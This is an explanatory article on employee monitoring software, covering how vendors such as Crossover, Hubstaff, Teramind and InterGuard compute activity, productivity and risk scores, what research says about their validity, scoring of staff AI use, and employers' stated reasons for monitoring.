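# Employee monitoring software: how productivity scores are made and what they do to workers

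## What employee monitoring software records

Employee monitoring software records workers' activity on computers and phones and reports it to their employer. Vendors sell it as time tracking, "workplace analytics" or security software. Critics call it "bossware". According to The Star's *Are ‘bossware’ tools tracking you?* (2026), that word caught on through a 2020 report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital privacy nonprofit. A typical product runs in the background of a work laptop. It counts keystrokes and clicks, records which applications and websites the worker has open, takes screenshots at intervals, and turns the data into charts and scores for a manager.

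Researchers use a wider term, electronic performance monitoring, for any technical means of observing and recording how people do their jobs, including warehouse scanners, cameras and recorded phone calls. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, trace the term to a 1987 definition, "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". The use of software to assign, schedule, evaluate, pay or discipline workers is a separate practice, usually called algorithmic management. A company can have monitoring without algorithmic management if, for example, a program logs the week's activity and a supervisor reads the log and decides what to do. Algorithmic management without monitoring is hard to arrange, since software that disciplines people needs some record to work from.

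### Counting keys and logging them

Keystroke counting records only how many keys a person pressed, or when, while keystroke logging records which keys, and so what the person typed. If a worker enters a ten-character password on her bank's website at lunch, a counter adds ten to the tally for that minute, while a logger stores the password. Munn (2024), in *Expansive and Invasive*, a survey of the products on the market, classes Monitask as a counter because it captures the number of keystrokes but not their content. Work Examiner, one of the products EFF looked at, advertised that it could capture private passwords.

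The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), written for the US Congress, pointed out that a record of keystroke counts can also show when a person took a break and for how long.

Monitoring software uses counts of recorded activity to compute the figures that managers see. An activity rate is the share of tracked time in which the worker used the keyboard or mouse, so 45 active minutes in a tracked hour is a rate of 75 percent. A productivity score is any single number that a monitoring product computes from recorded activity and presents as a measure of work. For example, the company Crossover's WorkSmart program computes an Intensity Score, which uses keystrokes and clicks or scrolls in ten-minute blocks.

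### From the device to the decision

Employee monitoring software collects data through an agent, a small program on the worker's computer or phone with permission to read what happens there. In 2020, EFF reviewed the marketing material, demonstrations and customer reviews of ten products, which are better evidence of what vendors offered than of what employers switched on. All ten products could take frequent screenshots, and some sent live video of the screen. Agents commonly recorded which applications and websites workers used and how much they typed and clicked each minute. Some also recorded the names of people a worker emailed and the subject lines. Products for phones nearly always recorded location. At least two vendors, StaffCop and CleverControl, let the employer turn on a webcam or microphone without the worker knowing.

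The agent sends its record to a server, now often the vendor's own cloud service. The software there files the data by person and time and sorts it into categories, such as work and non-work applications. Some of this sorting is based on content. Teramind, for example, can recognise words in an image of the screen, so it can read text even in an application it cannot otherwise inspect.

Managers see the results on a dashboard, a page of charts that compares workers and marks those who fall behind. The software often arranges screenshots on a timeline so that a manager can scroll back through someone's day. Administrators can also write rules that trigger alerts, and some services flag employees as "risky". Munn retells an online account of a worker at a British insurance firm who began typing a complaint about the monitoring to a senior manager. His team manager confronted him before he had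 finished it, because she had watched him type.

In that story, people looked at the screen and acted on what they saw. Other products build a consequence into the software. When EFF examined Time Doctor, it could let workers delete a screenshot they did not want their employer to have, but the deletion also removed the working time attached to it, without a manager having to decide anything.

For its September 2025 report *Digital Surveillance*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 11 research bodies, advocacy groups and trade associations. Eight warned that employers could make employment decisions from surveillance data without human review. One researcher gave the example of a hotel housekeeper who cannot finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor on the floor would hear the reason, but a system that tracks finished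 rooms records only that the room is unfinished, and the housekeeper may get a reprimand.

Products differ in how much of this path they cover. Munn placed them on two scales, one for how deeply a product intrudes and one for how many functions it has, and found four clusters:

| Munn's type | Example | What it offers the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware | Spytector | Hidden keystroke logging and little else |
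| Totalware | Teramind | Dozens of functions, including key logging, live screens and custom alerts |
| Soft bossware | ActivTrak | Time and web tracking, without keystroke logging or camera access |
| Productivity ware | Microsoft 365 | Ordinary office software whose administrators can search activity records and messages |

He concedes that the placements are rough and partly subjective. People tend to overlook the last row. A firm that has never bought a monitoring product may still be able to read its employees' emails and one-to-one chat messages through the administrator's tools in its office suite. After criticism of its individual Productivity Score, though, Microsoft switched to figures for whole departments.

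### Who sees the record

The employer sees most of the data, though how much reaches a line manager depends on the product and its settings. Workers see anything from nearly all of their own data to none. WorkSmart, which Crossover likens to a fitness tracker, shows workers graphs of their own activity. The visible version of Teramind shows workers that it is running but doesn't disclose everything it collects. The vendor and its business partners may also hold copies. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* reports that all nine platforms tested passed identifying worker data to outside companies.

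Employers can install monitoring software visibly or hide it from the worker. If it is visible, the worker may be able to start and stop it, often by clocking in and out, and the employer can see when it was off. If it is hidden, it runs as a background process that the worker has no ordinary way of noticing. An employer with administrative rights over a company laptop can install it remotely while the laptop is in the worker's home. Some vendors ask the employer to configure antivirus software beforehand so that it does not block the program. Nine of the ten companies in EFF's sample offered a hidden version, and EFF judged such products technically indistinguishable from stalkerware, the programs that abusive partners plant on phones. Nobody knows how many employers choose the hidden option, because they seldom advertise it and the workers being monitored are unaware of it.

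Workers who know they are being monitored may still not know how their employer uses the data or what the software counts as a violation. GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024) draws on 217 public comments that workers, unions, developers and trade groups sent to the White House. One complaint was that workers did not know how employers used their data. One worker, whose account appears in The Stack, had to scan their face to log in and then stay on camera all day while AI software checked the video for violations. The employer had named some violations, such as pointing a phone at the screen, but had not disclosed the full list.

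### From the typing pool to AI

Employers counted keystrokes long before they had computers. In the early 1900s, offices fitted typewriters with devices that counted strokes or lines, and posting each clerk's figures on a chart was thought to be a useful way to make the others work faster. Supervisors at telephone companies were already listening in on operators. Both practices suited scientific management, the engineer Frederick Taylor's programme of timing each step of a job and prescribing how to do it.

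By the 1980s computers did the tallying, and most data-entry systems came with a keystroke counter. In call centres, the automatic call distributor, which routed incoming calls to clerks, also recorded how many seconds each clerk took to answer, how long the call lasted and how often the caller went on hold. The supervisor's display showed each clerk's name, current status (talking, available or on break) and minutes in that status. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 4 to 6 million US office workers were evaluated partly on such statistics, but acknowledged that reliable figures did not exist.

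One of its cases is a Midwestern bank that began monitoring employees by accident. The data processing department had installed a device that logged every database query, to check that the computer was responding fast enough for other departments. Managers who received the itemised reports found that they could also use them to time individual employees, and some departments did. This is function creep, which means using data collected for one stated purpose, such as security, for another, such as discipline.

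The 1987 report gave Congress three options: take no federal action for the time being, first find out whether the stress of monitoring was an occupational health hazard, or legislate to fill gaps in the law. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* describes this as a recommendation to "wait and see", which slightly overstates the original, since it gave reasons both for acting and for waiting. On health, however, the report did lean towards more research. Existing studies had not separated the effects of monitoring from those of job design, machine pacing or poor lighting, so a law based on stress might be premature. Senator Paul Simon later took a bill, S. 516, to a U.S. Senate hearing. It would have left monitoring legal and required employers to give notice of it.

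In 2020, pandemic lockdowns sent office workers home, out of their managers' sight. In *More Than Monitoring*, Munn (2024) links monitoring software's move into the mainstream to this shift. He also thinks the software is partly new, and more than a digital version of Frederick Taylor's stopwatch, because it records finer detail, follows workers across devices throughout the day, and can quickly turn the data into scores.

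Older monitoring systems counted calls, while newer ones use AI to assess the tone and pitch of conversations with customers. In 2026, Burger King announced a chatbot in employees' headsets that checks, among other things, whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you" (Scientific American, *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*).

Employers now monitor much more than office desktops. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from August 2026, describes college administrators who read an adjunct professor's comments on students' personal essays, and conveyor-belt scanners that checked whether warehouse workers were inspecting hundreds of items an hour. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist who adjusted medication for patients with chronic illnesses and often needed an interpreter to talk to them, said her employer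 tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in her evaluations why she took so long. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, said employers can now combine such data into "dossiers" and use them to punish workers or try to predict what they will do. She added that many employers who use these tools do so openly and have employee boards review them.

### The harms in dispute

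Critics and researchers point mainly to four harms. The first is bias, where a tool rates some groups of workers lower for reasons unrelated to how well they work. People GAO interviewed in 2025 described productivity benchmarks based on samples with too few older or disabled workers, and voice software that gives lower scores to people with accents.

Monitoring can also reduce workers' autonomy, their control over how, when and in what order they do their work. As the 1987 report explains, some people work fast in the morning and slowly in the afternoon, but may produce as much in a day as a colleague with a steady pace. The difference does not matter if the employer looks only at daily output, but an employer with a minute-by-minute record can demand the morning's pace all day.

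Greater managerial power is harder to measure. It means an employer is more able to impose terms, pace or penalties that workers cannot contest or easily escape. Negrón observes that employers tend to try out the more intrusive tools on workers with the least power in the labour market. Some commenters whose submissions GAO reviewed in 2024 warned that employers could use the data to detect and deter union organising.

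Monitoring may also lead to lower pay and benefits. EFF found that vendors who marketed to distrustful managers often recommended tying bonuses or layoffs to the metrics. There is less evidence on benefits. GAO cites a study in which about a third of participants were concerned that employers could misuse surveillance in decisions such as firing people or denying them benefits and promotions, but that concern doesn't show that employers have done so.

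Research on these harms distinguishes developmental monitoring, which gives workers feedback and training, from controlling monitoring, which enforces targets and penalties. The same software can serve either purpose. Counterproductive work behaviour means deliberate acts that harm the employer or break its rules, such as theft, loafing or sabotage. Many results are correlations, written r, which range from -1 to 1 and show how closely two measures move together. A correlation of around 0.1 is small, because one measure then accounts for about 1 percent (0.1 squared) of the variation in the other.

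The four harms call for different kinds of evidence, and it would be a mistake to add them up on one scale. Theoretical models can show, under their assumptions, when an employer gains from monitoring and who loses. Controlled experiments can show that monitoring itself changed people's effort or stress, but they are usually short and participants have little at stake. Workplace studies involve real jobs and wages, but it is hard to separate the software's effects from those of everything else the employer did. Surveys reach many more workers but depend on what those workers know and are willing to report. Bias may be invisible to the person it affects, so a direct test of the tool is better evidence of bias than anyone's impression. Case records and legal findings can establish that a particular worker lost pay or a job over a score, but not how often that happens.

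## How keystrokes, clicks and screenshots become a score

Most vendors explain how they calculate their scores in help pages for customers. The formulas are short enough to work through by hand, and they differ so much that the same ten minutes can score near the bottom of one vendor's scale and at the top of another's.

### Crossover's Intensity Score

WorkSmart cuts the working day into ten-minute timecards. After analysing its users' activity, Crossover concluded that a card was "highly active" if it held at least 300 keystrokes and at least 50 mouse clicks or scrolls. The Intensity Score sets a worker's counts against those two figures and ignores anything above them:

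Intensity Score = (keystrokes, up to 300 + clicks or scrolls, up to 50) ÷ 350

A worker who types 187 keystrokes and clicks 33 times scores 220 ÷ 350, or 63 percent. If the worker types 412 keystrokes with the same 33 clicks, only 300 of the keystrokes count, so the score is 333 ÷ 350, or 95 percent.

Typing counts for most of the score. Someone who never touches the mouse can reach 86 percent (300 ÷ 350), while someone who uses only the mouse, to retouch photographs or scroll through a long contract, can get at most 14 percent. The keyboard cap is also easy to reach. A person typing 40 words a minute presses about 200 keys a minute, so she can reach 86 percent with 90 seconds of ordinary typing and add at most 14 points in the other eight and a half minutes.

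Crossover calculates a daily score by adding up the scores of the day's cards and dividing by the number of cards the worker should log, which is 48 for an eight-hour day. In its example, the card scores add up to 31.92, so the day scores 67 percent. Because the divisor is the expected number of cards, working a ninth hour raises the daily score. A worker who logs 54 cards at 60 percent each gets 67.5 percent for the day.

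The weekly score is the average of the best 240 cards, or 40 hours' worth. Suppose a worker has 216 cards at 70 percent and 24 cards at 10 percent, because she spent four hours in meetings. Her score for the week is 64 percent. If she then works another four hours at her usual pace, for a total of 44, the new cards replace the meeting cards in the best 240 and her score rises to 70 percent.

Crossover's *Activity Dashboard* describes two companion scores, Focus and Alignment. WorkSmart identifies the application in use each minute and assigns it to an activity category. Focus reflects how much the worker stays within applications from the same category. Alignment, from 0 to 100 percent, compares the minutes spent on each activity with a schedule set by the manager. A support engineer who abandons the schedule to deal with an outage would get a lower Alignment score, and probably a lower Focus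 score.

### The same ten minutes in six products

Several vendors measure the share of time that contains any input, regardless of how much. Hubstaff marks every second as active or inactive and divides the active seconds in each ten-minute segment by 600. In its own example, a worker who types for 30 seconds and then watches a training video for nine and a half minutes gets an activity rate of 5 percent. Monitask's *How activity levels are calculated?* describes a coarser method, which checks every ten seconds whether the worker has used the keyboard or mouse. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, counts how many minutes out of ten contain any input and uses the same ten-minute segments for billing.

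Teramind and WebWork base their scores on the volume of activity. According to Teramind's *Productivity Metrics FAQ*, the program scores keystrokes, clicks and mouse movement separately in each five-minute interval and keeps the highest of the three. About 60 keystrokes a minute earns 100 percent, as does continuous mouse movement. By default, WebWork scores each minute against a standard of 50 keystrokes, clicks or scrolls, then averages those scores.

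Imagine two workers. Ana presses one key every ten seconds for ten minutes, which makes 60 presses. Ben types 300 characters in the first 90 seconds and spends the rest of the time reading. If Teramind's scale rises in proportion to the number of keystrokes, the formulas give these results:

| Product | Ana: one key every ten seconds | Ben: 90 seconds of typing, then reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monitask | 100% | 15% |
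| Upwork | 10 minutes of 10 | 2 minutes of 10 |
| Crossover | 17% | 86% |
| WebWork, default setting | 12% | 20% |
| Hubstaff | 10% | 15% |
| Teramind | 10% | 50% |

Monitask would score Ana far higher than Ben, and WorkSmart would do the reverse. Neither score would show a manager what Ana typed or whether Ben needed to read.

An employer can get similarly different scores from a single product. WebWork offers three levels of sensitivity. On the Relaxed setting, Ana scores at least 60 percent because she had some input in every minute. On Strict, 50 percent of the score comes from the share of minutes with any input, 10 percent from "focus time" and 40 percent from the intensity of the input. Ana scores above 50 percent on this setting, which is higher than her score on the default. WebWork acknowledges that this happens for people with light, steady input. The employer has to pick one setting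 for the whole workspace, so programmers and sales staff are scored the same way.

The programs also differ in how long a pause must last before it counts as idle. ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary* lists a default of two minutes, while the default is ten minutes in Teramind and twenty in Hubstaff. Teramind starts counting idle time only after the ten minutes have passed, so it records a 15-minute absence as five idle minutes and a nine-minute break as active time.

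### How applications get their labels

Counts of keystrokes and clicks cannot distinguish a spreadsheet from a game, so most products rely on a list in which the employer has marked each application and website as productive, unproductive or neutral. The software then adds up the minutes in each category. DeskTime lets each team have its own list, since social media may be work for marketing staff and a distraction for everyone else. Hubstaff's *Idle Time vs. Unproductive Time*, a 2026 guide for managers, describes a video editor who spends much of the day on YouTube and TikTok. If every team used the same list, the editor would look like one of the least productive people on the team.

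Vendors differ in how they treat unlabelled applications. In InterGuard, every application is neutral until someone rates it. ActivTrak categorises them as "undefined" and counts undefined time, along with unproductive time, as "non-business" time. An accountant who starts using a new tax database may therefore accumulate non-business hours until an administrator labels it. Administrators can also change labels later. Teramind normally applies a new label only to new activity, but an administrator can choose to update past records too, which can change a worker's productive hours for the previous month.

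The label applies to the application, whatever the person does in it. When someone stops typing, ActivTrak keeps the label of the last application, so time spent not typing while Gmail is open counts as "productive passive". The company admits that it cannot tell what a passive user is doing. ActivTrak says its dashboard's Strict Mode marks a whole interval as unproductive if it contains any unproductive activity. With half-hour intervals, one minute on a shopping site would mark all thirty minutes as unproductive on the chart.

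### Who looks at the screenshots

Screenshots are meant to supply the context that the counts lack. Upwork takes six an hour and files them in a "work diary" next to the counts for each segment, where the client can compare them. At that rate, a manager of ten full-time workers would have 2,400 images a week to review. Monitask tells employers that reviewing the screenshot timeline is the best way to see whether someone is productive, but Hubstaff puts screenshots last in its guide to a five-step weekly review. It advises managers to open them only if something still looks inconsistent after checking trends and finished work.

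Crossover's WorkSmart software now tags timecards with descriptions of what the worker was doing, such as "Using AI." Crossover tells users to check this tag by opening the card's screenshot and activity log and looking for a visible AI tool or application titles such as ChatGPT or Claude. They can then give the tag a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The company uses the votes to improve the tagging, but frequent thumbs-down votes on a tag may also flag the card for manual review, so workers who keep disputing the software's description may be inspected more closely. Crossover's *Building an AI Coach for WorkSmart* also describes using the same data to give workers real-time advice.

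### Composite scores and risk scores

A composite score combines activity with labels. InterGuard's *Activity Productivity* publishes its weights, which are points per minute of the workday:

| Minute spent | Points |
|---|---|
| Active in a productive application | +2 |
| Active in a neutral application | +1 |
| Inactive or not logged in | −1 |
| Active in an unproductive application | −2 |

A worker who spends five hours of an eight-hour day in productive applications, one in neutral ones and two away from the keyboard scores 600 + 60 − 120, or 540 points. If she spends one of the five productive hours on the telephone instead, she loses the 120 points she would have earned and another 60 for inactivity, and ends the day with 360. If she had browsed an unrated website for that hour, she would have lost only 60 points. InterGuard then ranks each person within the group, so the top scorer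 of nine appears as 1/9. The company gives no reason for choosing these weights, and different weights could change the ranking.

InterGuard's customers can see the weights, but Prodoscore's listing on Google Workspace gives no formula. The listing describes a single score that machine-learning algorithms produce from "thousands of daily activities" in email, sales software and other office tools. A worker with a low score would have no way to repeat the calculation or find the activity that lowered it.

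Risk scores use similar arithmetic to find people who may leak data or break rules. In Teramind, an employer writes rules and gives each one a risk level of low (1), moderate (2) or high (3). The score is the number of alerts multiplied by the level, so two breaches of a high-risk rule make 6, as do six breaches of a low-risk rule. Teramind says this helps catch people who commit many minor infractions. The employer decides what counts as a breach and how much it matters, so a department with more rules, or stricter ones, will look riskier, although Teramind calls the score an objective way to compare departments. An older Teramind article describes a rule based on colleagues' behaviour, which can assign a high risk to someone whose time on websites exceeds the departmental baseline by more than 20 percent.

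*User Risk Scoring*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a score based on a weight for each policy, the number of breaches, thresholds measured by machine learning, and a weight for each user, called a "risk amplifier", which starts at 1. An administrator can change the policy weights and put users on a watchlist. The vendor calls the model "fully explainable", and it is in the sense that an administrator can trace how each flag arose, but this does not make the score a measured probability that the person will do harm.

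### What the scores leave out

Vendors openly acknowledge the main gap in activity scores, which is work that involves little typing or clicking. Upwork warns clients that phone calls, reading and thinking will show low activity. Teramind's help page explains that Activity % can be low for an employee who was working, because reading, meetings and calls involve little input. Monitask says software developers can score lower because they spend a lot of time thinking about code. Equipment also affects scores. Hubstaff's mobile apps record no keyboard or mouse activity, and touchscreens tend to produce lower rates than a mouse. People who dictate because they cannot easily type would presumably score lower too.

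Some vendors nevertheless describe time as if it were output. Flowace's *Terminology Guide (Productivity UseCase)* divides the hours spent in productive applications by the hours logged and describes the resulting percentage as a measure of "output quality". ActivTrak goes further and converts such hours into a number of workers. *New Research Indicates Large-Scale Employee Underperformance* (Sibayan, 2025) reports ActivTrak's finding that companies lose the productivity of 130 workers for every 1,000 they employ. Such a figure depends on how applications are labelled and how many productive hours the vendor thinks a day should contain, so it does not show that 130 people's work went undone.

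Researchers have tested how much such data can reveal by comparing them with workers' own accounts of the day. In *Mind the Gap*, Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020) asked 1,066 Microsoft software developers to rate their productivity each day on a five-star scale, and 81 took part. The researchers matched the 1,479 ratings submitted over five weeks with records of how long each developer had spent in each type of application. Time spent coding explained 7 percent of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of about 0.26). Adding the time in every other application raised the share explained to about 9 percent.

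The share rose sharply, to 34 percent, when the model allowed for some people habitually giving more stars than others. It rose to 47 percent when the researchers also added what the developers had reported about the day, such as bad sleep, travel or frequent interruptions. Calendar data on meetings did not raise it further. Differences in how people use a rating scale therefore explain part of the weak result for application time, and self-ratings are an imperfect standard because people misjudge their own days. Still, the result was weak even for programmers, whose core work happens on a screen, and even with detailed data from both their desktops and their laptops. Beller and colleagues point out that the program still missed off-screen work and could not measure how difficult a task was.

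A recent attempt with machine learning did little better. In *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues recorded the computer activity of 17 knowledge workers, who also reported their mood, stress, productivity and other states during the day. A model using 25 measures of activity predicted these reports with a mean squared error of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 6, about 8 percent lower than the 0.85 from guessing each person's own average every time. Because the study had so few participants and gave one error figure for all the states together, the result is weak evidence about productivity in particular.

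Both studies used self-reports as the standard, and neither tested a commercial score against finished work. But they suggest that a manager who can already guess a person's average day would learn only a little more from the activity record.

### Scores for using AI

Some employers now score staff on their use of AI tools, and monitoring vendors have added measures to do this. ActivTrak divides the time a person spends in AI tools by their productive time, so 42 minutes in a day with seven productive hours is 10 percent. Insightful labels a team "Champions" if its members average at least an hour a day in AI tools and at least 40 percent of them use AI daily, and "Dabblers" if it falls short on both. Because these figures measure time, someone who gets a usable answer in two minutes adds less to them than someone who spends all afternoon getting one.

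Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that AI agents at the cybersecurity company Mimecast send managers regular updates on each employee's AI use and "token efficiency" (tokens are the units of text a language model processes). Tim Seamans, the vice president in charge of AI at Mimecast, says the company rewards people for the value they create, not for how much they use AI or how much time it saves. He also says employees who do not adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend towards a rating of under-delivering. Managers may well judge value separately from AI use, though they will have the usage reports when they write performance reviews.

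Employees elsewhere are unsure how the figures affect their performance ratings. 404 Media's *Salesforce’s Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies* describes a dashboard that tracks each team's use of certain AI tools and shows who has not yet earned training badges. An employee told the outlet that staff believed AI use already counted toward ratings or soon would. A company spokesperson said the boards had nothing to do with performance.

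There is a case for counting how much staff use a tool. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, argues that a leaderboard can get hesitant developers to experiment, and that a team cannot benefit from a tool nobody has tried. Usage figures are easy to collect, and one person HR Dive interviewed said the figures let executives show the board that staff are adopting technology the company has spent heavily on.

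### What happens when the score becomes a target

When people have a reason to raise a measure, it stops being a good measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and Amazon set up internal rankings of token use to encourage experiments, then scrapped them after employees ran AI tools on useless tasks to climb the rankings. An engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* of "tokenmaxxing", or running up token use on purpose, to avoid standing out as a low user rather than to reach the top of the leaderboard.

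*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full text of every query that staff at a large Chinese medical-device company sent to the company's internal AI assistant. Only 14.8 percent of eligible employees tried the assistant in its first month. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the quota and fined them 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

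The quota got people to try the assistant, and within three months 59 percent of employees had used it at least once. But the counts looked suspicious. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12 percent were exactly 200 and 95 percent were no higher than 220. Queries also surged at the end of the month. The researchers classified the queries with a language model, which they checked against human judges, and found that 31 percent were exact repeats or unrelated to work. Someone who saw only the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that employees were enthusiastic about AI.

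The company later cut the quota to 100 because branches complained about the time it took to meet. Some branches told their staff at once, some told them months later, and some didn't tell them at all that year, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, 26 of them repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell by about 3, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 percent.

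The sales result is less certain because it covers just over 500 people in eight branches, and the researchers could not tell from the data whether they sold more because they had more time or because they used the assistant better. The evidence of padding is stronger because the researchers could read the queries. They studied AI queries rather than keystrokes, but a keystroke is easier to fake than a plausible question. A device that keeps the pointer moving would score 100 percent in Teramind, where continuous mouse movement is enough, and would also count as activity in Hubstaff. It would not raise a Crossover score, which depends on keys, clicks and scrolls.

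A worker can also raise a score without faking anything, by choosing tasks that register as activity. Under Crossover's formula, answering ten emails scores higher than reading the report they are about. Hubstaff's guide similarly advises managers not to set a required activity level, because that changes the definition of success from good output to "the appearance of being busy".

### The vendors' own warnings

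Hubstaff discourages quotas and scoring based on activity rates, and says that people at 25 percent and people at 75 percent can both be working productively. In its guide, the company says it would be unfair to compare a programmer who is active for 400 of 600 seconds (67 percent) with an account executive who takes notes during a call and is active for 60 seconds (10 percent). It recommends comparing people with their own past figures and with peers who do similar work. Workstatus, which uses the same formula, discourages quotas in almost identical words on a page it updated in June 2026.

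The vendors do not always follow this advice. Hubstaff's help page also says that activity levels show "exactly how productive you or your team are". Its guide calls 20 to 40 percent healthy for days full of meetings, but Workstatus colours everything up to 30 percent red. A manager who glances at a red bar beside a name is unlikely to check whether that person was in meetings all day.

ActivTrak sets a default goal of seven productive hours a day, and its *Glossary* defines "Achieving" as meeting or exceeding that goal. The software labels people "underutilized" if they fall more than about 20 percent short, so someone who averages 5.5 productive hours gets that label. For customers on higher plans who opened their accounts before November 6, 2024, the default goal was six hours and the margin was 30 percent, so the same person would be labeled "healthy" for the same work.

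## What employers say the monitoring is for

Employers give several reasons for monitoring staff, and each requires a different record. To bill a client, a company needs to know when a contractor worked. To find out who took a customer list, it needs to know who copied the file, and typing speed is irrelevant.

### What vendors promise

Vendors set out most of these reasons on their websites, where employers go to compare products. Laksanadjaja and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2024), in *Uncovering the Web of Secrets Surrounding Employee Monitoring Software*, examined the sites of 15 vendors in May and June 2023 and recorded which benefits and risks each one mentioned. Some of their counts were:

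| Benefit promised | Vendors (of 15) | Risk mentioned | Vendors (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | 15 | Lack of transparency | 9 |
| Better security | 12 | Intrusion on privacy | 8 |
| Better mental health and well-being | 9 | Damage to relations with staff | 7 |
| Easier compliance | 8 | Harm to mental health and well-being | 4 |
| Fair decisions | 3 | Micromanagement | 4 |
| Spotting inappropriate behaviour | 2 | Lower productivity | 2 |

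Only four of the 15 vendors mentioned risks on their home pages. When vendors discussed risks, they often advised employers on how to manage them, for example by telling staff about the monitoring, though 13 vendors offered a hidden mode. Laksanadjaja and Oviedo-Trespalacios object that this advice leaves employers to deal with problems that vendors build into the product.

The study found 26 kinds of benefit and six kinds of risk, but these totals are hard to compare because the researchers drew the benefits from the vendors' sites and took five of the six risks from earlier research. The number of vendors making each claim is better evidence. Every vendor promised higher productivity, and only two warned that monitoring could lower it. The researchers also left out blogs and help centres, where vendors such as Teramind admit the gaps in their scores. An employer may not read those pages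 until after buying the product.

### Output and fair appraisal

Managers without data judge people by impressions, which tend to favour whoever sits nearby or talks well in meetings. A productive remote worker may go unnoticed. If software measured everyone the same way, she would at least have a record to point to when the manager decides on raises.

In Tech.co's *Should You Be Using AI To Track Employee Productivity?*, Sam Naficy, the chief executive of Prodoscore, says an average employee can use monitoring data as a "blueprint" for working more like a great one, and that reviews become more objective when they draw on it. He also says a falling score might prompt a manager to ask whether someone is having trouble at home, and that employees see their own data first.

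A blueprint of a great employee is useful only if the software records what makes that employee great. A saleswoman who closes many deals may send a lot of email because she has many customers, and a colleague won't gain as many customers just by sending as much email. Scoring everyone by the same formula keeps a manager's favouritism out of the calculation, but it doesn't guarantee fairness, because people whose jobs involve more typing still score higher.

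Kyle Elliott, a career coach who works with technology executives, told Tech.co about a director at a Fortune 500 company who moved her mouse throughout their call so she would not show up as idle. This is one anecdote, though anyone whose employer tracks idle time has the same incentive to look active. Elliott also thinks scores let managers avoid hard conversations by pointing to keystrokes instead of explaining what is wrong with the work.

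Judging whether monitoring raises output requires workplace studies, because vendors' own figures are little help. Monitask said on its site that most teams see an increase of 10 to 80 percent, a range too wide for an employer to plan around.

### Paying remote contractors

Suppose a company in Texas hires a programmer in Brazil by the hour. The company cannot tell whether she worked the 40 hours on her invoice, and she cannot prove that she did. A record of her working time protects both of them, and without one the company might hire someone local.

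Crossover's *WorkSmart turns remote doubt into global trust* argues that most US technology companies "won't pay top dollar to people they can't see", so the software gives workers abroad access to jobs that would otherwise go to locals. It also presents the software's record of work as protection against unpaid overtime. One executive it quotes says he worked 50 or 60 hours a week when nobody tracked his time, and now works 40.

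Checking billed hours is one of the better uses of monitoring, because the record bears directly on what the client is paying for. If someone bills for a day when their computer was off, the client has reason to question it. The record is less useful for showing that the hours were worth the money, which the client can judge only from the code.

Billing by the hour requires start and stop times, and perhaps an occasional screenshot to settle disputes. WorkSmart also scores activity and takes webcam photographs, which workers can review and delete before submission. Crossover tells workers that it evaluates them on results and that clicks do not equal performance, so it is unclear why it needs a score based on keystrokes and clicks. Extra hours can also raise the weekly score, which fits poorly with the promise of a 40-hour week.

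Crossover says that WorkSmart users are "66% more productive", but the page with this claim gives no comparison group and does not explain how the company measured productivity.

### Data theft by insiders

An employee with permission to open the customer database can copy it without breaking into anything. Passwords and firewalls keep outsiders away, but they do little to stop someone who already has the password. To catch an employee who steals data, an employer needs some record of what employees do with their access.

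*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 sources. It divides insiders into people who cause harm by accident, people who intend it, and opportunists. The first group is the largest. One common detection method is behaviour analytics, in which software learns how each account is normally used and flags departures. If a clerk who opens 20 customer files a day copies 4,000 on a Sunday night, the software alerts the security team.

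The threat is real, though its size is hard to measure. The review repeats an estimate that 15 percent of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property, but the figure comes from DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats.

The vendors' websites cast doubt on Gelman and colleagues' argument that insiders are the true target of workplace surveillance. All 15 vendors in the Delft study sold productivity tracking. Twelve promised better security, but only seven could track what employees did with files, which is the record an investigator would want first. Thompson and Molnar, cited by Laksanadjaja and Oviedo-Trespalacios, found that employers often give cybersecurity as a reason for using monitoring software but use it for that purpose less than expected.

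### Insider trading and financial records

Unlike most employers, financial firms can say that the law requires them to keep staff communications. These records can help investigators look into insider trading, which means buying or selling securities based on important information that the public does not have. If a banker learns that a client is about to buy a company and tells her brother to buy its shares first, investigators need to establish who knew what and when, and old messages may be the best evidence.

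In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep the communications they send and receive for at least three years. The rule covers only communications relating to the firm's "business as such", including internal memos. Investment advisers must keep theirs for five years, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* (2025). The U.S. Code's *Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information* also requires advisers to have written policies "reasonably designed" to stop staff from misusing inside information.

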